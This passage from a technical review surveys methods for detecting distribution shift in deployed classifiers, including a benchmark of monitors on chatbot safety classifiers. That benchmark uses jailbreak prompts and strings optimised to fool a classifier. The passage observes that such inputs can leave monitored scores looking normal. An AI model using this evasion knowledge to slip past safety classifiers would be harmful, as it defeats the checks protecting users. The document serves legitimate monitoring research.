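- three strengths of rotating, moving and enlarging the images
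- tiny changes designed to fool the classifier
- removing some or all images of one class
- two combinations of these.

Each alteration affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the images concerned. With two datasets and five random splits, this makes 30 runs for each kind of shift.

They reduced each image to 32 numbers with principal components, random projections or autoencoders, or to ten with the classifier's probabilities. In one set of tests, they applied the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to each number separately and divided the significance level by the number of tests (the Bonferroni correction) to keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%. In the other set, they used MMD with the median width on at most 1,000 new images, to limit computation. They also compared the counts of predicted classes and tested whether the domain classifier's accuracy exceeded 50%. The table shows the percentage of shifts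 that each method detected.

| What the test compares | Separate tests, 100 images | 1,000 | 10,000 | MMD, 100 images | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 36 | 54 | 72 | 28 | 55 |
| Principal components | 36 | 54 | 63 | 38 | 55 |
| Random projection | 27 | 55 | 68 | 31 | 54 |
| Untrained autoencoder | 33 | 56 | 77 | 43 | 61 |
| Trained autoencoder | 38 | 55 | 69 | 38 | 59 |
| Output probabilities | 47 | 70 | 79 | 35 | 50 |
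| Predicted class only | 22 | 46 | 57 | – | – |
| Domain classifier | 21 | 51 | 67 | – | – |

Separate tests on the output probabilities did best overall, even though most of the shifts were not label shifts. A classifier tends to make less confident predictions on distorted images, even when the predicted class stays the same. Tests on the predicted class alone miss this drop in confidence, and with 100 images they detected less than half as many shifts. MMD did worse than the separate tests on the same probabilities, perhaps because most of these probabilities are close to 0 or 1, which makes the median width too large to detect small differences, as with the Blob data.

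The autoencoder with random weights did at least as well with MMD as the trained one. Learning to reconstruct images evidently didn't make the features more sensitive to these shifts.

Averages over such different shifts are a poor guide to any one of them. With 10,000 images, tests on the output probabilities detected every case of strong noise but only 10% of cases of weak noise, not far above the 5% expected from false alarms. Removing images of one class is a true label shift, yet the tests detected only 7% of these cases with 100 images and 70% with 10,000. Each class makes up about a tenth of the data, so removing 10% of its images removes only about 1% of all images.

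When only 10% of the images were altered, a detector watching the output probabilities caught 25% of shifts with 100 images, 54% with 1,000 and 66% with 10,000. When all the images were altered, it caught 64%, 84% and 86%. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that outlier detection, which looks for individual unusual inputs, may suit the 10% case better. The moderation platform's case is similar, because coded slang grows by only eight percentage points. But outlier detection would help only if individual coded posts looked unusual, and they may not, because the platform already received 200 of them a day before the change.

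### Two harmless shifts and a check with a few labels

Two of the shifts that Rabanser and colleagues detected were harmless. One was in COIL-100, a collection of photographs of 100 objects from all sides. They used the views from 0 to 175 degrees as the reference and the views from 180 to 355 degrees as the new data. The tests clearly detected the difference, but the classifier was as accurate as before.

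The tests also found a difference between MNIST's own training and test images, which researchers had long treated as random samples from the same source. Many of the images that the domain classifier scored as most typical of the test set were sixes. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, while those in the test set are more open and centred. A separate test on the sixes gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰.

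To tell harmful shifts from harmless ones, Rabanser and colleagues ranked the new images by how confidently the domain classifier classified them as new. They then compared the deployed classifier's predictions for the top-ranked images with the true labels. If the deployed classifier is often wrong on these images, the shift is probably harmful. This required labels for 0.1% to 1% of the sample, or 10 to 100 labels for 10,000 images.

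However, accuracy on these images isn't the same as accuracy on all traffic. On the moderation platform, a good domain classifier would rank coded posts highest, and reviewers would find that the moderation classifier was wrong on 60% of them, while its overall error rate would be 8.7%. Reviewers would also find a 60% error rate on coded posts before the slang had spread, so the operator needs to know how common these posts are as well as how often the classifier gets them wrong.

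### What a domain classifier needs

A domain classifier learns what distinguishes the new queries, so the operator doesn't have to choose a summary in advance. But it needs enough data to learn this, which is why it found so few shifts with 100 images. Roschewitz and colleagues left it out of their comparison because the operator must train a new one for every batch.

Its accuracy can also stay close to 50% when the shift is serious. Even if it recognises every coded post, it correctly labels only 10% of the new posts and 98% of the old ones, which gives an accuracy of 54% when there are equal numbers of each. With about 1,400 held-out posts, half of them old, 54% would be three standard errors above guessing.

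A detector with a fixed cut-off can therefore miss such a change indefinitely. *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) used a domain classifier that raised an alarm when its AUC reached 0.6. The AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random new record above a random old one, counting ties as half. For coded slang the best possible AUC is 0.54, so it could reach 0.6 only by chance, and more data would make that less likely.

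Singh's experiment used census records with 14 fields and shifted only the age field, by 5 to 20 years. The domain classifier detected the change on at most 46% of the days, while Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests reached 90%. MMD with its default kernel detected almost nothing, possibly because the fields were not rescaled. Singh describes no rescaling, and the data include a weighting variable with values in the hundreds of thousands. Without rescaling, a 20-year difference in age barely affects the distance between two records. The experiment also suited Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests because they check each field separately and only one field shifted. Like the angular kernel statistic, they can miss a change in how the fields relate to each other.

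*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) instead trains the domain classifier on feature attributions, which estimate how much each feature contributed to a prediction. This focuses the test on changes in the features the deployed model uses.

### Which embeddings?

Roschewitz and colleagues compared outputs and embeddings on chest X-rays, mammograms and photographs of the retina. They ran Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on the outputs and MMD tests on the first 32 principal components of the embeddings. The output tests were clearly better at detecting changes in how common a disease was, and the embedding tests found fewer than half of these. The embedding tests were better at detecting covariate shifts. When the mix of scanners in the mammograms changed, the output tests detected about 25% of shifts with 250 examinations, while tests on embeddings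 from any trained network detected at least 80%.

When the proportion of women among the chest X-ray patients changed, the output tests raised an alarm less than 5% of the time, no more than would be expected from false alarms alone. The classifier's own embeddings also did poorly on this shift. A network trained to recognise pneumonia doesn't need to represent a patient's sex. Encoders trained without labels did much better, detecting 85% of these shifts with 250 images and all of them with 1,000. An encoder trained only on everyday photographs was sometimes better than one trained on medical images. An earlier benchmark on retinal images, cited by Roschewitz and colleagues, ranked MMD below both outputs and domain classifiers. The choice of encoder may partly explain why the results differ.

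One solution is to run both tests and apply the Bonferroni correction. With 1,000 images, the combination detected nearly every kind of shift more than 80% of the time, while each test alone failed on one kind.

For text, embeddings also seem to reveal more than surface features. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) used several measures to compare sets of 1,000 real prompts that users had sent to OpenAI's chatbots between April 2023 and May 2024. One measure, MAUVE, compares how two sets of embeddings are distributed, with 1 meaning no difference. It averaged 0.96 for random sets, 0.61 for different groups of users, 0.54 for different periods and 0.05 for different places. BLEU, which measures overlap in short sequences of words, fell only from 0.57 for random sets to 0.49 for different user groups. Perplexity, which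 measures how surprising a language model finds the prompts, also stayed closer to its value for random sets. The comparisons used no alarm threshold, so they give no false-alarm rates.

With a good text encoder, the kernel may matter less. *Doubly Robust Deep Kernel Tests for Structured Outcomes* (2026) tests for differences between outcomes recorded as text, using embeddings from a small language model. On oncology notes, with a sample size of 1,500 and a 5% significance level, the basic test and a version with a learned deep kernel both had a power of 0.83. *ASK-NN* (Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev, 2026) uses no kernel and instead counts the reference points whose nearest neighbour in the pooled sample is also a reference point. It did about as well as kernel tests on tasks such as detecting machine-written text.

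### Every summary has blind spots

If a summary gives two different inputs the same numbers, a detector that watches only the summary cannot tell when one replaces the other. *Doubly Robust Deep Kernel Tests for Structured Outcomes* points out that different texts can have the same embedding, so even a characteristic kernel on embeddings may miss a difference between the texts.

A detector that watches outputs misses far more kinds of change. Suppose a classifier computes its score as a weighted sum of the 768 numbers in an embedding. The embedding can then move in 767 independent directions without changing the score. If all the new traffic moved along one of them, the distribution of scores would stay the same. MMD on the embeddings can detect such a change, which is why Leong ran it alongside a test on the scores.

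Rabanser and colleagues acknowledged that it is easy to construct shifts that a summary misses, but speculated that such shifts would be very rare unless somebody caused them on purpose. The X-ray results suggest otherwise for outputs, since an ordinary change in the mix of patients produced a shift that they missed. On a moderation platform, some users cause such shifts on purpose by wording abusive posts so that the classifier scores them like harmless ones, and each success makes the scores less informative.

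It makes sense for the moderation platform to test both the classifier's probabilities and embeddings from a separate general-purpose text encoder. The probabilities are best for detecting changes in how common abuse is, and the encoder may represent differences in wording that the classifier ignores. Two tests, each at half the significance level, need only slightly more data than one test at the full level. Running the encoder on every post takes some computing time, and the operator has to use the same version for the reference sample and the new posts, because an update to the encoder would otherwise look like a change in the traffic.

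## How fast and how reliable are these detectors on working classifiers?

Leong tested several detectors on four classifiers that screen prompts to chatbots for harmful content. Two of them, DeBERTa and Text-Moderation, are small networks that Leong fine-tuned for the task. The others, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, are language models about a hundred times larger. Each test stream began with 500 harmless prompts, followed by 300 prompts of one of five new kinds:

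- paraphrases of harmful prompts, written by a language model
- prompts in Singlish, which mixes English with other languages
- harmful passages placed inside long harmless texts
- real attempts to talk chatbots out of their safety rules (jailbreaks), from public collections
- harmful prompts followed by a string of characters that a program had optimised to fool DeBERTa.

With 20 random seeds and two window lengths, this made 800 runs.

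### The sliding-window test

The main detector watches only the classifier's scores. It compares the latest w scores, with w = 100 or 200, with the first w scores of the stream, which serve as a frozen reference. The measure is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic,

D = max over x of |F_window(x) − F_reference(x)|

where F(x) is the share of scores at or below x. If 95% of the reference scores are at or below 0.1 but only 60% of the latest scores are, D is at least 0.35.

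The usual significance tables for D assume a single test, but this detector recomputes D after every prompt. Leong therefore ran the detector on 50 streams of harmless prompts, recorded the highest D in each, and set the threshold at the 97th percentile of these values. With only 50 streams, that percentile depends almost entirely on the two highest values, so the threshold is imprecise.

A run counted as a valid detection if the alarm came after the shift and the detector stayed silent on a separate stream of 500 harmless prompts. This happened in 694 of the 800 runs, or 86.8%. The average delay was 39.7 prompts with a window of 100 and 45.6 with a window of 200. Every shifted stream eventually set off an alarm, so the 106 failures were all false alarms. The detector raised an alarm before the shift in 68 runs and on the harmless stream in 45, with seven runs counted in both groups.

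On the harmless streams, the false-alarm rate was 2.0% for Text-Moderation, 3.0% for Llama Guard, 8.0% for ShieldGemma and 9.5% for DeBERTa. These rates come from short streams. The detector could not raise an alarm during the first 2w prompts, where w is the window length, so each stream of 500 harmless prompts tested it on only 300 prompts with the shorter window and 100 with the longer one. Over all runs, it raised 113 false alarms in just under 320,000 harmless prompts, or about one in 2,800. At that rate, a platform with 10,000 queries a day would get three or four false alarms daily. Making false alarms less frequent would require a higher threshold, which would increase the detection delay beyond 40 prompts.

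### Why the delay depends on both the classifier and the shift

The table shows the average delay in prompts over both window lengths, counting only valid detections.

| New prompts | DeBERTa | Text-Moderation | Llama Guard | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases | 28.4 | 34.6 | 69.6 | 85.6 |
| Singlish | 32.2 | 33.2 | 93.9 | 83.3 |
| Long texts | 24.5 | 29.6 | 47.2 | 43.9 |
| Jailbreaks | 23.5 | 24.8 | 42.4 | 27.6 |
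| Optimised strings | 36.5 | 25.3 | 27.9 | 27.7 |

Paraphrases took the two large models more than twice as long as optimised strings. For DeBERTa the order was reversed.

If k of the 100 scores in the window come from shifted prompts, D is roughly k/100 times the distance between the score distributions of shifted and harmless prompts. That distance is at most 1. In one experiment with DeBERTa, the threshold was 0.292, so an alarm would take about 29 shifted prompts even if their scores did not overlap at all with those of harmless prompts. DeBERTa's delays are close to this minimum. A longer delay means that the classifier scores shifted prompts more like harmless ones, so it takes more of them to reach the threshold. How similar the scores are depends on the combination of classifier and prompt.

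DeBERTa was the slowest of the four on the program's strings, probably because the program had optimised them against DeBERTa. Inputs made to look safe to a classifier can leave its scores looking normal, so a monitor that watches only those scores may miss them.

Leong looked for a simpler rule for predicting the delay. Across the four classifiers, the spread of scores on harmless prompts had a correlation of 0.97 with the average delay. The correlation was only 0.21 among six small networks of the same family, so the first result mostly reflected the difference between small and large models. The effect of the pairing of classifier and shift is also unclear. It accounts for 19% of the variation in delay among the valid detections, but only 2% to 3% when the analysis assigns long delays to the 106 failed runs. Operators therefore need to measure delays on their own classifier.

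### Small admixtures

In these runs, the new prompts replaced all the harmless traffic at once. On a real platform, they would more likely make up a small share of it. If that share stays at r, D settles at or below r, and a window test with a threshold above r can raise an alarm only by chance.

CUSUM and EWMA don't have this limit because they accumulate evidence over many prompts. Leong compared them with the window test in a simulation based on DeBERTa's scores for paraphrases. The simulation used streams of 5,000 prompts and a target false-alarm rate of 5%.

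| Detector | Smallest share detected in at least 80% of streams | Average delay at that share | Average delay at a share of 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window test, w = 100 | 20% | 365 | 1,421 |
| CUSUM | 4% | 931 | 88 |
| EWMA | 4% | 917 | 97 |

At a share of 12%, the window test detected only 55% of the shifts, while CUSUM detected all of them. CUSUM and EWMA might detect shifts at even smaller shares than 4%, the smallest in the simulation. The comparison slightly favored the window test, because its actual false-alarm rate was 8%, compared with 6% for CUSUM and 4% for EWMA.

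On the moderation platform, 931 posts arrive in a little over two hours. However, the simulation drew scores from a normal distribution cut off at its ends, used only 20 streams for each share and started every detector at the moment of the shift.

### A larger reference sample made more difference than a different test

An earlier version of Leong's paper reported that a betting test was better than the window test at detecting a small share of paraphrases among the prompts. In that comparison, the share rose to 30% over 50 prompts. The betting test detected the change in all ten streams, and the window test detected it in only four. But the betting test used 500 harmless scores as its baseline, while the window test used only 100.

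When Leong gave the window test the same 500 scores, its threshold fell from 0.292 to 0.187. It then detected the change in all ten streams, after an average of 71.5 prompts, compared with 122.6 for the betting test. This fits the arithmetic above, since a share of 30% produces a D of at most about 0.30, which is barely above the old threshold but well above the new one. Leong withdrew the original claim. The result is encouraging for operators because harmless reference queries are usually easy to collect.

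Leong also tried a conformal test martingale that starts a new bettor at every prompt. With the same settings for all four classifiers, it had false-alarm rates of at most 1%, whereas the window test needed a separate threshold for each classifier. But the martingale was less sensitive than the window test on the large models. When the share of shifted prompts rose gradually to 20%, the martingale detected the change in 13% of Llama Guard's streams and the window test in 97%.

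### MMD on embeddings

Leong ran an MMD test on the classifiers' embeddings in 120 streams, and it detected the shift in every one after exactly 100 prompts. The delay was fixed because the program tested only full windows of 100 prompts, the first of which began at the shift. No window mixed old and new traffic, so this delay cannot be compared with those in the table.

The test also raised false alarms on five of 120 windows of harmless prompts, close to the 5% rate it was designed for. At that rate, a platform with 10,000 queries a day and a new window every 100 queries would get about four false alarms a day.

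MMD detected almost nothing when Singh shifted a single field, but Leong replaced all the traffic with prompts on different subjects, which probably changed much of each embedding.

### False alarms on mixed traffic

Most of the harmless prompts in these experiments came from a single dataset. Real traffic is more varied, so Leong assembled 3,768 harmless prompts from five sources, including general conversations, creative writing and requests for code, and scored them with DeBERTa. The window test's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. After Leong reset the threshold using a sample of the mixed traffic, the rate fell to 2.6%.

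Creative writing prompts caused most of the increase in false alarms. DeBERTa wrongly scored 62% of them as harmful, and Leong removed these before the test, but the remaining prompts still had a distinctive pattern of scores. Without this filtering, the false-alarm rate would probably have risen further.

The evidence on CUSUM's false-alarm rate on the mixed traffic conflicts. The rate rose to 100% in one run, but only from 6.1% to 6.6% in another run of nominally the same experiment. Leong could not reconcile the two results and makes no claim about CUSUM on such traffic. This matters because CUSUM was one of the two detectors that did best on small admixtures.

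A conventional threshold can also fail because the batches are too small. Credit-scoring companies often use the population stability index, or PSI, which sorts values into bins and computes

PSI = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) log(pᵢ/qᵢ)

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of new and reference values in bin i. A common rule raises an alarm at 0.2, whatever the batch size. But with ten bins and n new records, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 9/n, which is 0.18 for 50 records, and rare categories can push it higher. In Singh's simulation of 30 days without any change, PSI raised an alarm on every day with batches of 50 records, on 29 days with batches of 100, and on fewer than two with batches of 200. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, whose threshold takes the sample size into account, averaged less than one false alarm in 30 days at every batch size. A 5% test should average 1.5, so Singh's version was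 evidently stricter than its nominal level.

### An attempt to restore coverage after an alarm

Leong also tested whether an alarm could trigger an automatic correction based on conformal prediction, which replaces the classifier's single answer with a set of plausible answers. The method uses labelled calibration examples to set a cut-off so that the set contains the right answer for a target share of queries, here 90%. Coverage is the share actually achieved. If the set contains both "harmful" and "harmless", or neither, the system abstains.

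The guarantee holds only while new queries resemble the calibration examples. On paraphrases, Llama Guard's coverage fell from 89% to 17.5%. The standard remedy is to give more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new traffic. Leong estimated these weights with a domain classifier on the embeddings and limited each weight to between 0.1 and 10.

For three of the four classifiers, the domain classifier separated old from new prompts perfectly, so every calibration example received the minimum weight of 0.1. Equal weights have almost the same effect as no weights, and Llama Guard's coverage on paraphrases rose only to 19%. Weighting raised DeBERTa's coverage on paraphrases from 39.5% to 78.5%, but added only two percentage points on the optimised strings.

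Part of the problem was overfitting, because the embeddings have 768 to 4,096 dimensions and there were only a few hundred prompts. When Leong randomly split harmless prompts into two groups, a domain classifier on Text-Moderation's embeddings got 94% of its training prompts right but did hardly better than chance on prompts it hadn't seen. Reducing the embeddings to 32 principal components made the weights informative again. On jailbreaks, the only shift where Leong measured the effect, this raised coverage from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma.

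Even these gains may be worth little. Leong did not measure how often the system abstained, and a system that always returns both answers has 100% coverage without deciding anything. The calibration examples were also all harmless, while the shifted prompts all counted as harmful, and no weighting of harmless examples can show how a classifier scores harmful ones.

### What the alarms responded to

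The same mismatch limits what the detection results show. The reference prompts were harmless and most of the shifted prompts were harmful, so even a classifier that correctly flagged every shifted prompt would have set off an alarm. Leong states that the benchmark measures how well detectors catch a constructed change in scores, not how well they catch a loss of accuracy.

The coverage figures suggest that alarms came later when the classifier was doing worse. Since all the shifted prompts in that test counted as harmful, coverage before reweighting is the share that the classifier confidently scored as harmful. The two large models had coverage of 17.5% and 19% on paraphrases, and the alarm took 70 and 86 prompts. The two small models had coverage of about 80% on jailbreaks, and the alarm took 24 or 25 prompts. Over the 12 combinations with both figures, coverage and delay have a rank correlation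 of −0.85. A classifier that gave every harmful prompt a low score would have triggered no alarm.

Some of the test prompts were also faulty. Between 14% and 20% of the paraphrases that Leong checked were refusals by the model meant to write them, as were 20% to 30% of the Singlish prompts. The program cut off every text after 1,000 characters, which left 200 of the 300 long texts with no harmful content. The detector still raised alarms on these streams, with average delays of 25 to 47 prompts, but it was mostly reacting to long harmless text.

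### Chest X-rays and the arrival of COVID-19

*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence on naturally occurring changes, using 239,235 chest X-rays taken at a Canadian hospital group between 2016 and 2020. A classifier checked each image for 14 findings. The detector applied an MMD test to the classifier's outputs combined with features from an autoencoder. It compared 500 images from one 30-day period with 500 from an earlier one, with a 30-day gap between them.

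The test detected the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, both with a delay. The second alarm makes sense because the reference had moved forward and by then contained images from the wave. The classifier's AUC remained stable throughout. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) likewise found, in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, a controlled study of X-ray classifiers, that an alarm did not establish that a classifier had become worse.

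Kore and colleagues also created artificial shifts by replacing part of a sample of 4,000 images with images from one group of patients. Replacing 5% with images from patients aged 18 to 35 was enough to trigger an alarm, but for patients over 65 it took 30%. Group size explains part of the difference. Young patients made up 6% of the total, so the replacement raised their share to nearly 11%. Older patients already made up 62%, so replacing 30% of the sample raised their share only to 73%. But group size cannot explain why the detector was also more sensitive to additional inpatients, the largest patient class, than to additional outpatients.

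The test's sensitivity depended heavily on sample size. With 4,000 images, it detected an increase in male patients once 40% of the sample had been replaced. With 500 images, the p-value never fell below 0.1, however large the increase. A small hospital may need months to take 4,000 chest X-rays, so a test that works well in a large hospital group could be too slow for a small hospital.

### Replaying hospital records

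Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, studied a model that predicts whether a patient will die in hospital within two weeks. Using the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals, they simulated the model's deployment day by day and ran an MMD test on its outputs for the last 14 days. The 14-day windows revealed a shift in April 2020, during the first wave and lockdown. Comparing the whole pandemic period with earlier data revealed no shift, apparently because the longer window diluted a brief change.

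The detector also reacted to changes in how often one hospital ordered two kinds of blood test. It did not react when two hospitals replaced their troponin test, which helps diagnose heart attacks, with a more sensitive version. An operator would probably have expected the opposite, because replacing a test seems like a bigger change than ordering one more or less often.

In *KAISEN* (2026), a CUSUM monitor on clinical risk models detected 40 of 48 artificial shifts, after about 3,000 patients on average, but also raised 27 false alarms. The test used three random seeds, with 16 runs for each. All 27 false alarms came from one seed, and seven of the eight missed shifts came from another. Errors in the estimated baseline would produce this pattern. A higher threshold eliminated the false alarms but made detection slower.

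Baselines can be far weaker than that. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes a pilot in a Bern intensive care unit that recorded 223,840 predictions but covered only 212 admissions. For their CUSUM analysis, the researchers estimated the baseline mean and standard deviation from the first two of six time windows. A standard deviation estimated from two normally distributed values is less than a quarter of the true one about 20% of the time. The warning level of four estimated standard deviations would then be less than one true standard deviation.

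### Monitoring in hospitals today

Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, installed a monitoring platform at two hospital trusts in Britain's National Health Service and ran two commercial chest X-ray tools on old images. Their CUSUM adjusts for each patient's age and sex, which a model uses to estimate the probability p that the tool will report a given finding. To detect a doubling of the odds, the CUSUM adds log(2/(1 + p)) if the tool reports the finding and subtracts log(1 + p) if it doesn't. An unexpected report counts for more, adding 0.60 to the total when p is 0.1 but only 0.29 when p is 0.5. An influx of older patients, who have more findings, therefore doesn't look like a change in the tool.

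Luis and colleagues set each threshold by simulation so that the chance of a false alarm over the study was about 5%. The charts showed few signs of drift, and some of these could have occurred by chance because every finding had its own charts. The results cover only one of the two trusts, because the platform deleted the other's raw data after 30 days, before the researchers extracted them. An operator who wants to investigate alarms later needs to keep the data for longer.

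The Mayo Clinic monitors 17 algorithms in daily use, which together run more than 10,000 times a week. Most of them outline organs or process images and are not classifiers. Staff use control charts and Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests, among other methods, but some of the most useful signals came from counting how often each algorithm ran (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026, *State of the AI*).

The weekly count dropped to zero for two algorithms. In one case, somebody had changed the description attached to a type of scan, so the images no longer reached the algorithm. In the other, a change in the technical infrastructure had the same effect. Another chart showed a sudden peak because a new user was reviewing the results of the wrong algorithm. Before systematic monitoring began in 2024, radiologists often had to report missing results themselves.

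A rise in technical failures of an algorithm that outlines arteries in the head and neck took longer to explain, because each failure looked like a separate problem. In the annual review, Cook and colleagues found that many of the failures involved a new type of CT scanner, which often produced larger images and thinner slices than the algorithm could handle. When it failed, specialists had to outline the arteries by hand, and the median turnaround time rose from 19 to 44 minutes.

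## Does an alarm mean that the classifier makes more errors?

No. A shift in the queries can leave the error rate unchanged or even lower it, and the error rate can rise while the queries stay the same. Let p(x) be the share of traffic that input x made up before a change, and q(x) its share afterwards. Let e(x) be the chance that the classifier is wrong on x according to the old right answers, and e′(x) the same chance according to the new ones. The error rate then changes by

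Σ [q(x) − p(x)] e(x) + Σ q(x) [e′(x) − e(x)]

The left-hand sum is the effect of changes in the mix of queries, and the right-hand sum is the effect of changes in which answers are correct. On the moderation platform, the spread of coded slang adds 4.6 percentage points to the error rate, all from the change in the mix. The policy change adds 4.7 points, all from the change in correct answers.

Detectors that watch inputs, embeddings or scores respond to the differences q(x) − p(x) but take no account of e(x) or e′(x).

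### Shifts that do no harm

The shift to rear views of objects in COIL-100 was harmless, and some shifts even improve accuracy. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) reports a test in which TabPFN, a network pretrained to classify rows of tables, predicted income from 1994 census records. With men's records as the reference and women's as the new data, accuracy rose by 9.5 points.

*Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) tested a tumour-detection model on images from two outside sites. Images from both sites differed greatly from the reference images, for example because of different scanners or staining, but the model became much less accurate at only one site. The paper calls input shift an "unsigned" measure because its size does not show whether the change helps or harms.

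Whether a shift causes more errors depends largely on whether it moves inputs towards the boundary between classes, where most errors occur. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) illustrates this with two round clusters of points, one for each class, whose centres are four standard deviations apart. The larger class shrinks from 70% of the data to 30%, a change that any detector would soon flag. But a classifier with its boundary halfway between the clusters misclassifies 2.3% of each class, so its overall error rate stays at 2.3%.

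The operator also has to decide how much harm to tolerate. *When to Trust a PFN* counts a shift as harmful only if accuracy falls by more than 4.8 points, because with 1,280 test cases, sampling noise could explain a smaller drop. The spread of coded slang would count as harmless under that rule, although it more than doubles the number of errors. It makes more sense to base the tolerance on how much harm the errors do, as with the platform's 6% limit. The sample size then affects only how long it takes to find out whether the error rate exceeds the limit.

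### Two worlds with the same queries

Suppose a platform receives only two kinds of post, A and B, in equal numbers, and its classifier flags A. If the rules ban only A, the classifier is always right. If the platform has just banned B as well, the classifier is wrong on half of all posts. The posts, embeddings and scores are identical in both cases, so a monitor that receives nothing else is equally likely to raise an alarm in either. If it detects the problem 90% of the time after the new ban, it also raises a false alarm 90% of the time without it. More traffic does not help, and *Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) describes a similar case in which no amount of unlabelled data is enough to determine how the new data should be labelled.

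The same ambiguity arises when the inputs do change. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) shows that the same new inputs can imply different error rates under covariate shift and label shift. For example, suppose the earlier classifier, which flags 80% of abusive posts and 2% of harmless ones, flags any post that contains a certain phrase, and the share of posts with that phrase rises from 5.9% to 17.6%.

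If we assume label shift, abuse has risen from 5% to 20% of traffic and the error rate is now 5.6%. If we assume covariate shift, a post with the phrase is still 68% likely to be abusive, and the error rate is 6.5%. Only the second rate exceeds a limit of 6%, but the unlabelled posts are the same in both cases, so they can't show whether the shift is harmful.

Garg and colleagues prove that even with complete knowledge of the old labelled data and the new inputs, nobody can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data unless assumptions about the shift leave only one possible p(y|x) for that data. Estimating accuracy is then as hard as finding the best possible classifier for the new data. According to *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023), estimating the new class frequencies has the same problem.

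An operator who assumes covariate shift or label shift can solve the problem in theory, but cannot fully check either assumption without new labels. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves a similar impossibility for sets of plausible answers, and notes that old labelled data and new inputs are not enough to tell how far such an assumption is from the truth.

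### Monitoring labelled errors

The most direct solution is to label a random sample of new posts and run the earlier CUSUM for a rise in errors from 4.1% to 8.7%, which adds 0.74 for each error and subtracts 0.049 for each correct answer. After the change, the average gain per label, D, is 0.020. With a threshold of 6.9, which guarantees an average run length of at least 1,000 labels, the alarm takes, to leading order,

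6.9 / 0.020 ≈ 340 labels

At 100 labels a day, this is about three and a half days. The guarantee is modest, since 1,000 labels take only ten days.

With these increments, the total drifts upwards only if the error rate is above 0.049/(0.74 + 0.049), or 6.2%, which happens to be close to the platform's limit. When many easy posts arrive and the error rate falls to 3.0%, the total drifts downwards faster than before. The policy change raises the error rate to 8.8% and triggers an alarm after about 330 labels, provided the reviewers apply the new policy.

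The sample has to be random. If reviewers check only posts whose authors appeal against a decision, they will never see abuse that the classifier let through.

Podkopaev and Ramdas developed a test that raises an alarm only if the error rate exceeds its old level by more than a chosen tolerance:

1. Use labelled reference data to compute an upper bound on the old error rate.
2. After each new label, compute a lower bound on the new error rate that is valid at every moment of the stream, not just at one preset time.
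3. Raise an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance.

Like the betting tests described earlier, the test limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm. It needs no assumption about the kind of shift, so it covers concept shift. Labels can arrive late or in batches, but the test cannot raise an alarm until they do.

The reference sample must be large. With 1,000 labelled posts and a 2.5% chance that the bound is wrong, the simplest upper bound, from Hoeffding's inequality, lies 4.3 points above the measured error rate. Adding the platform's tolerance of 1.9 points gives an alarm level of about 10.3%, so the test would probably never detect a rise to 8.7%. With 10,000 labelled posts, the alarm level falls to about 7.4%. Podkopaev and Ramdas recommend tighter bounds that account for the low variance of rare errors. An operator with a fixed limit, such as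 6%, can compare the lower bound with that limit and does not need the reference sample.

When the data may keep shifting, the test checks the average error rate since monitoring began, so it is slow to detect late changes. If the platform's error rate is 4.1% for 100 days and then jumps to 8.7%, the average takes about 70 more days to reach 6%. To reduce this delay, Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at every label and raising an alarm as soon as any of these tests does.

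If each test has at most a 0.1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, the average run length is at least 1,000 labels. This is the same guarantee as CUSUM's above, except that it holds for any error rate up to 6% instead of only at 4.1%. To leading order, this raises the delay from 340 labels to at least 1,200, or 12 days. The operator has to decide whether limiting alarms over small increases in errors is worth the longer delay.

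*Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) applies change-point detection to a model's losses and finds that the delay is shorter when expected loss increases more, so the most harmful shifts are detected fastest. A detector that compares inputs would instead react fastest to the largest change in the inputs.

### Stretching a few labels

Reviewers can label only 1% of the platform's posts, but a language model could label the rest cheaply and imperfectly. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine the two kinds of label. They estimate the error rate as

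(errors found by reviewers) + η × (apparent errors on unlabelled posts − apparent errors on labelled posts)

where each term is a rate, and an apparent error is a disagreement between the deployed classifier and the second model. For example, suppose reviewers find errors in 8% of their posts. The second model disagrees with the classifier on 5% of those same posts and on 7% of the unlabelled ones. The reviewers' sample was evidently easier than average, and with η = 1 the corrected estimate is 10%.

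The second model's mistakes affect both terms in brackets equally on average, so they cancel out. The estimate is therefore unbiased however bad the second model is, and Zhang and colleagues can guarantee a limit on false alarms without assuming anything about its quality. A good second model makes the estimate more precise. If n posts have true labels, N do not, and true and apparent errors have correlation ρ, the best η reduces the variance by a share of

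ρ² / (1 + n/N)

With a correlation of 0.5, the platform's 100 labels a day would be as informative as about 133. The best η depends on data the operator does not yet have, so Zhang and colleagues estimate it from the most recent steps.

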